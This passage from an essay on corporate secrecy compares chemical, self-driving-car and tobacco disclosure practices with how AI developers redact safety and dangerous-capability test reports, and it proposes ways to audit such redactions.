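D is the sum of the squared differences between a company's cost shares and the industry average. If the average company spends 60 percent on materials and 20 percent on each of two other categories, a company that spends 40, 30 and 30 percent has a D of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. That company may have found a cheaper way to make the product, which its rivals could discover from the schedule. An increase of one standard deviation in D raised the chance that a company stopped publishing by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for the same increase in market share.

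Berger and colleagues tested companies' motives for secrecy by looking at profits. Managers who withhold information to escape scrutiny usually harm the company, so its profits should fall. If they are keeping rivals from copying it, its profits should rise compared with those of similar companies that still publish. The study matched each company that stopped publishing with a similar one in the same industry that continued, and found that gross profits at the companies that stopped rose by 6.3 percent relative to those that continued. Secrecy also made the companies' shares harder to trade.

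Secrecy may have caused less of the rise than it seems, because companies that expected higher profits may have stopped publishing to protect them, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with AI developers is also limited. The schedule describes factories and reveals little about how well top managers do their jobs, so managers had little to hide in it and competition was the likelier motive for secrecy. An AI developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are different because a bad result reflects directly on the decision to release the model.

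The researchers also invited 410 managers to take a survey. Most of the 32 who replied said that publishing their schedule would give competitors a significant advantage. This would be weak evidence on its own, because few managers replied and most people think their own secrets are valuable, but it agrees with the profit figures.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to AI models, because they also rely on machine learning and their safety records reveal how companies train them. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 to find out why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what regulators require. Half the interviewees worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology. All of them saw benefits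 in sharing.

The interviewees said that the records could reveal how a company defines safety, how its machine learning works, where its cars fail and who might be legally responsible for an accident. The first two matter for competition, the fourth for lawsuits, and the third for both. One interviewee described going through the images that a model had misread, working out why, adding similar images to the training data and testing the model again. AI developers use failed safety tests in much the same way. A record of failures is therefore embarrassing and also shows rivals what to train on.

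Even the choice of what to record can be valuable. One company had learned that a person lying on the road was a good indicator of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, and used this to find such collisions in its data. Another had a team of 600 to 700 people labelling data.

Companies often give other reasons for not sharing, such as the privacy of people in the videos and the difficulty of handling so much data. The interviewees did not think these were the main obstacles. Most of their companies already blurred faces, for example. Sandhaus and colleagues call such reasons "false pretexts", and in this case they concealed a commercial reason.

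How much the companies would lose is less clear. "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one interviewee said, but the interviewees worked almost entirely with their own companies' data and had little basis for comparison. Another complained that self-driving cars around San Francisco were collecting the same data over and over. If so, some companies may be guarding data their rivals already have. A company can therefore sincerely believe a secrecy claim that is wrong. Fines for lying would not prevent such claims, but a reviewer who had seen several companies' data could correct them.

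Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, particularly since the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. The participants worked with the data but may not have decided what to publish. However, they were anonymous and had less reason than a company spokesperson to give a flattering explanation.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could share dangerous road situations in a common simulator without sharing the models that handle them. One interviewee's company was working on a way for several companies to improve a shared model without showing one another their data. The researchers think incentives are a bigger obstacle than tools, and the fracking registry's results with separate lists support this view.

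### The comparison with tobacco

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare them with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, make a more careful version of this argument, drawing on tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. They identify four ways in which a company can keep others from learning about a risk:

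- It can influence what research people do, for instance by not running a test whose result it fears.
- It can control who sees the results.
- It can affect how far people trust the evidence, for instance by dismissing an outside test as unrealistic.
- It can avoid acknowledging the risk at all.

Only the second of the four practices involves withholding an existing result. A reviewer could find every redaction in a report justified even if the company was doing the other three. Similarly, METR learned of problems with Anthropic's tests that had never been in the report. Ezell and Bucknall propose remedies including moving risk assessments outside the company, limiting confidentiality, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to run certain experiments.

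One reply is that known scandals are a biased sample, since people study tobacco because the companies got caught. Suppose that 100 industries keep secrets about safety, that 10 of them are concealing a serious danger, and that half of those 10 are found out. Historians would have five scandals to study, all involving dishonest secrecy, even though 90 of the 100 industries were honest. This is a good objection to inferring from tobacco that AI companies are probably hiding something. But it doesn't show that concealment is rare, because the sample also leaves out the five industries that were never caught.

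The scandals are still a useful guide to how concealment works. The EPA's reviews since 2016 are much better evidence of how often it happens, because they include the secrecy claims that turned out to be valid. AI developers have also published alarming results about their own models, so the tobacco industry is a poor comparison for at least some of them.

### What carries over to AI

In California and New York, an AI developer can redact a safety document without any official routinely reading the original, which is roughly how the EPA treated chemical companies in the 1980s. If AI developers respond as chemical companies did, they will redact more as they learn that nobody challenges them. Both states require developers to describe their redactions, so outsiders could count them each year, but the count would miss anything a developer left out of a summary.

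Broad definitions of confidential information carry over to AI too. Anthropic's policy protects "other confidential business information", almost the same phrase that chemical companies have used for decades. But a narrower definition doesn't help much if nobody enforces it. US law did not allow confidentiality for health and safety studies, but companies still claimed it for more than a fifth of them. A public-interest exception for AI, like the one Hattingh proposed, could also fail without enforcement.

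Researchers could adapt several of the older methods to AI.

| Method | What would suggest a pretext | What researchers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample of claims | Reviewers reject many of them | Access to the withheld text |
| Follow what happens after a developer withholds something | Its model later does worse in outside tests than similar models | A dated list of what each developer withheld |
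| Look at the timing | Omissions increase before a share sale or a vote on a new law | The same list |
| Offer a format without the sensitive details | Developers still withhold the results | Agreement on what the format should contain |

The second and third methods would be hard to use because there are so few leading AI developers. Accounting researchers can compare many companies, but a pattern among a dozen developers might easily be chance. A random sample of claims is more practical. If 40 percent of claims were bad, a sample of about 90 would usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points of that.

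AI secrets go out of date much faster than chemical ones. Industry representatives told GAO that they would not mind justifying their claims again after five years or more, since the need for secrecy often fades. New AI models come out every few months, so a year would be more sensible for AI, except perhaps for training methods that stay useful across many models. Slow review is also much more harmful for AI. The EPA is supposed to decide within 90 days, but its April 2025 figures showed 17,364 cases still under review. If an AI developer's claim waited in such a queue, the public would have little use for the information by the time the claim was rejected.

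The other big difference is misuse, which mostly harms people outside the company. California's fracking rule, which made companies list everything, would be reckless if applied to instructions for handling pathogens. The Korean test wouldn't work for such material either, because a developer that withholds it to protect the public might not earn any more by doing so.
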